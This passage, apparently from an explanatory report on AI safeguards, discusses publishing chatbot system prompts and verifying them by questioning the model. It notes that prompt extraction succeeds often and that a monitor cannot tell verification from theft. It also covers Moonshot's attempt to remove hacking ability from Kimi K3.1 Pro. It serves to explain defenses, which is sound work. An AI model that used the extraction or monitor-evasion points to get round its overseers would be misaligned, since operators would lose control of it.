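
Some companies publish their prompts. Anthropic publishes part of Claude's, and xAI has put Grok's on the code-sharing site GitHub. Zheng and colleagues found that Grok described its instructions without resistance, which they regard as a deliberate choice rather than a weakness. Publishing a prompt removes the reason to extract it, lets users look up why the chatbot refused something, and lets auditors compare what the chatbot does with what its operator told it to do. The drawbacks are that rivals can copy the text and attackers get it without effort, though extraction rates in recent tests were high enough that many of them could have obtained it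 anyway.

A published prompt may be incomplete or out of date. Outsiders can check it by questioning the model, as Willison did with Claude Fable 5.1 and Zheng and colleagues did with Grok. A monitor like AdvGuard might have blocked both checks, since it can't distinguish verifying a prompt from stealing it. A company that publishes its whole prompt has no reason to block such questions, and allowing them would make the published prompt more credible.

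### Removing the ability

A developer can also try to build a model that lacks a dangerous ability, so that getting past a refusal gains nothing. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

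This is probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming and reasoning skills, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Removal might work better for abilities that depend on a few specialized facts. Removal also takes the ability away from people with good reasons to use it, in this case security staff who test their own systems.

Where removing an ability from the model works, it has an advantage over every defense that depends on blocking queries, because the model can't produce the answer even for an attacker with unlimited queries and a complete map of its refusals. Removal should remain effective even after the developer releases the weights, at least until someone trains the ability back in.

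Auditors can measure an ability directly by giving the model tasks, without having to interpret refusals, but they can't tell from the results whether a weakness is deliberate. Anyone who tested Kimi K3.1 Pro without having read Moonshot's announcement would have found a model that was very good at hacking, with no sign that the company had tried to make it worse at it.
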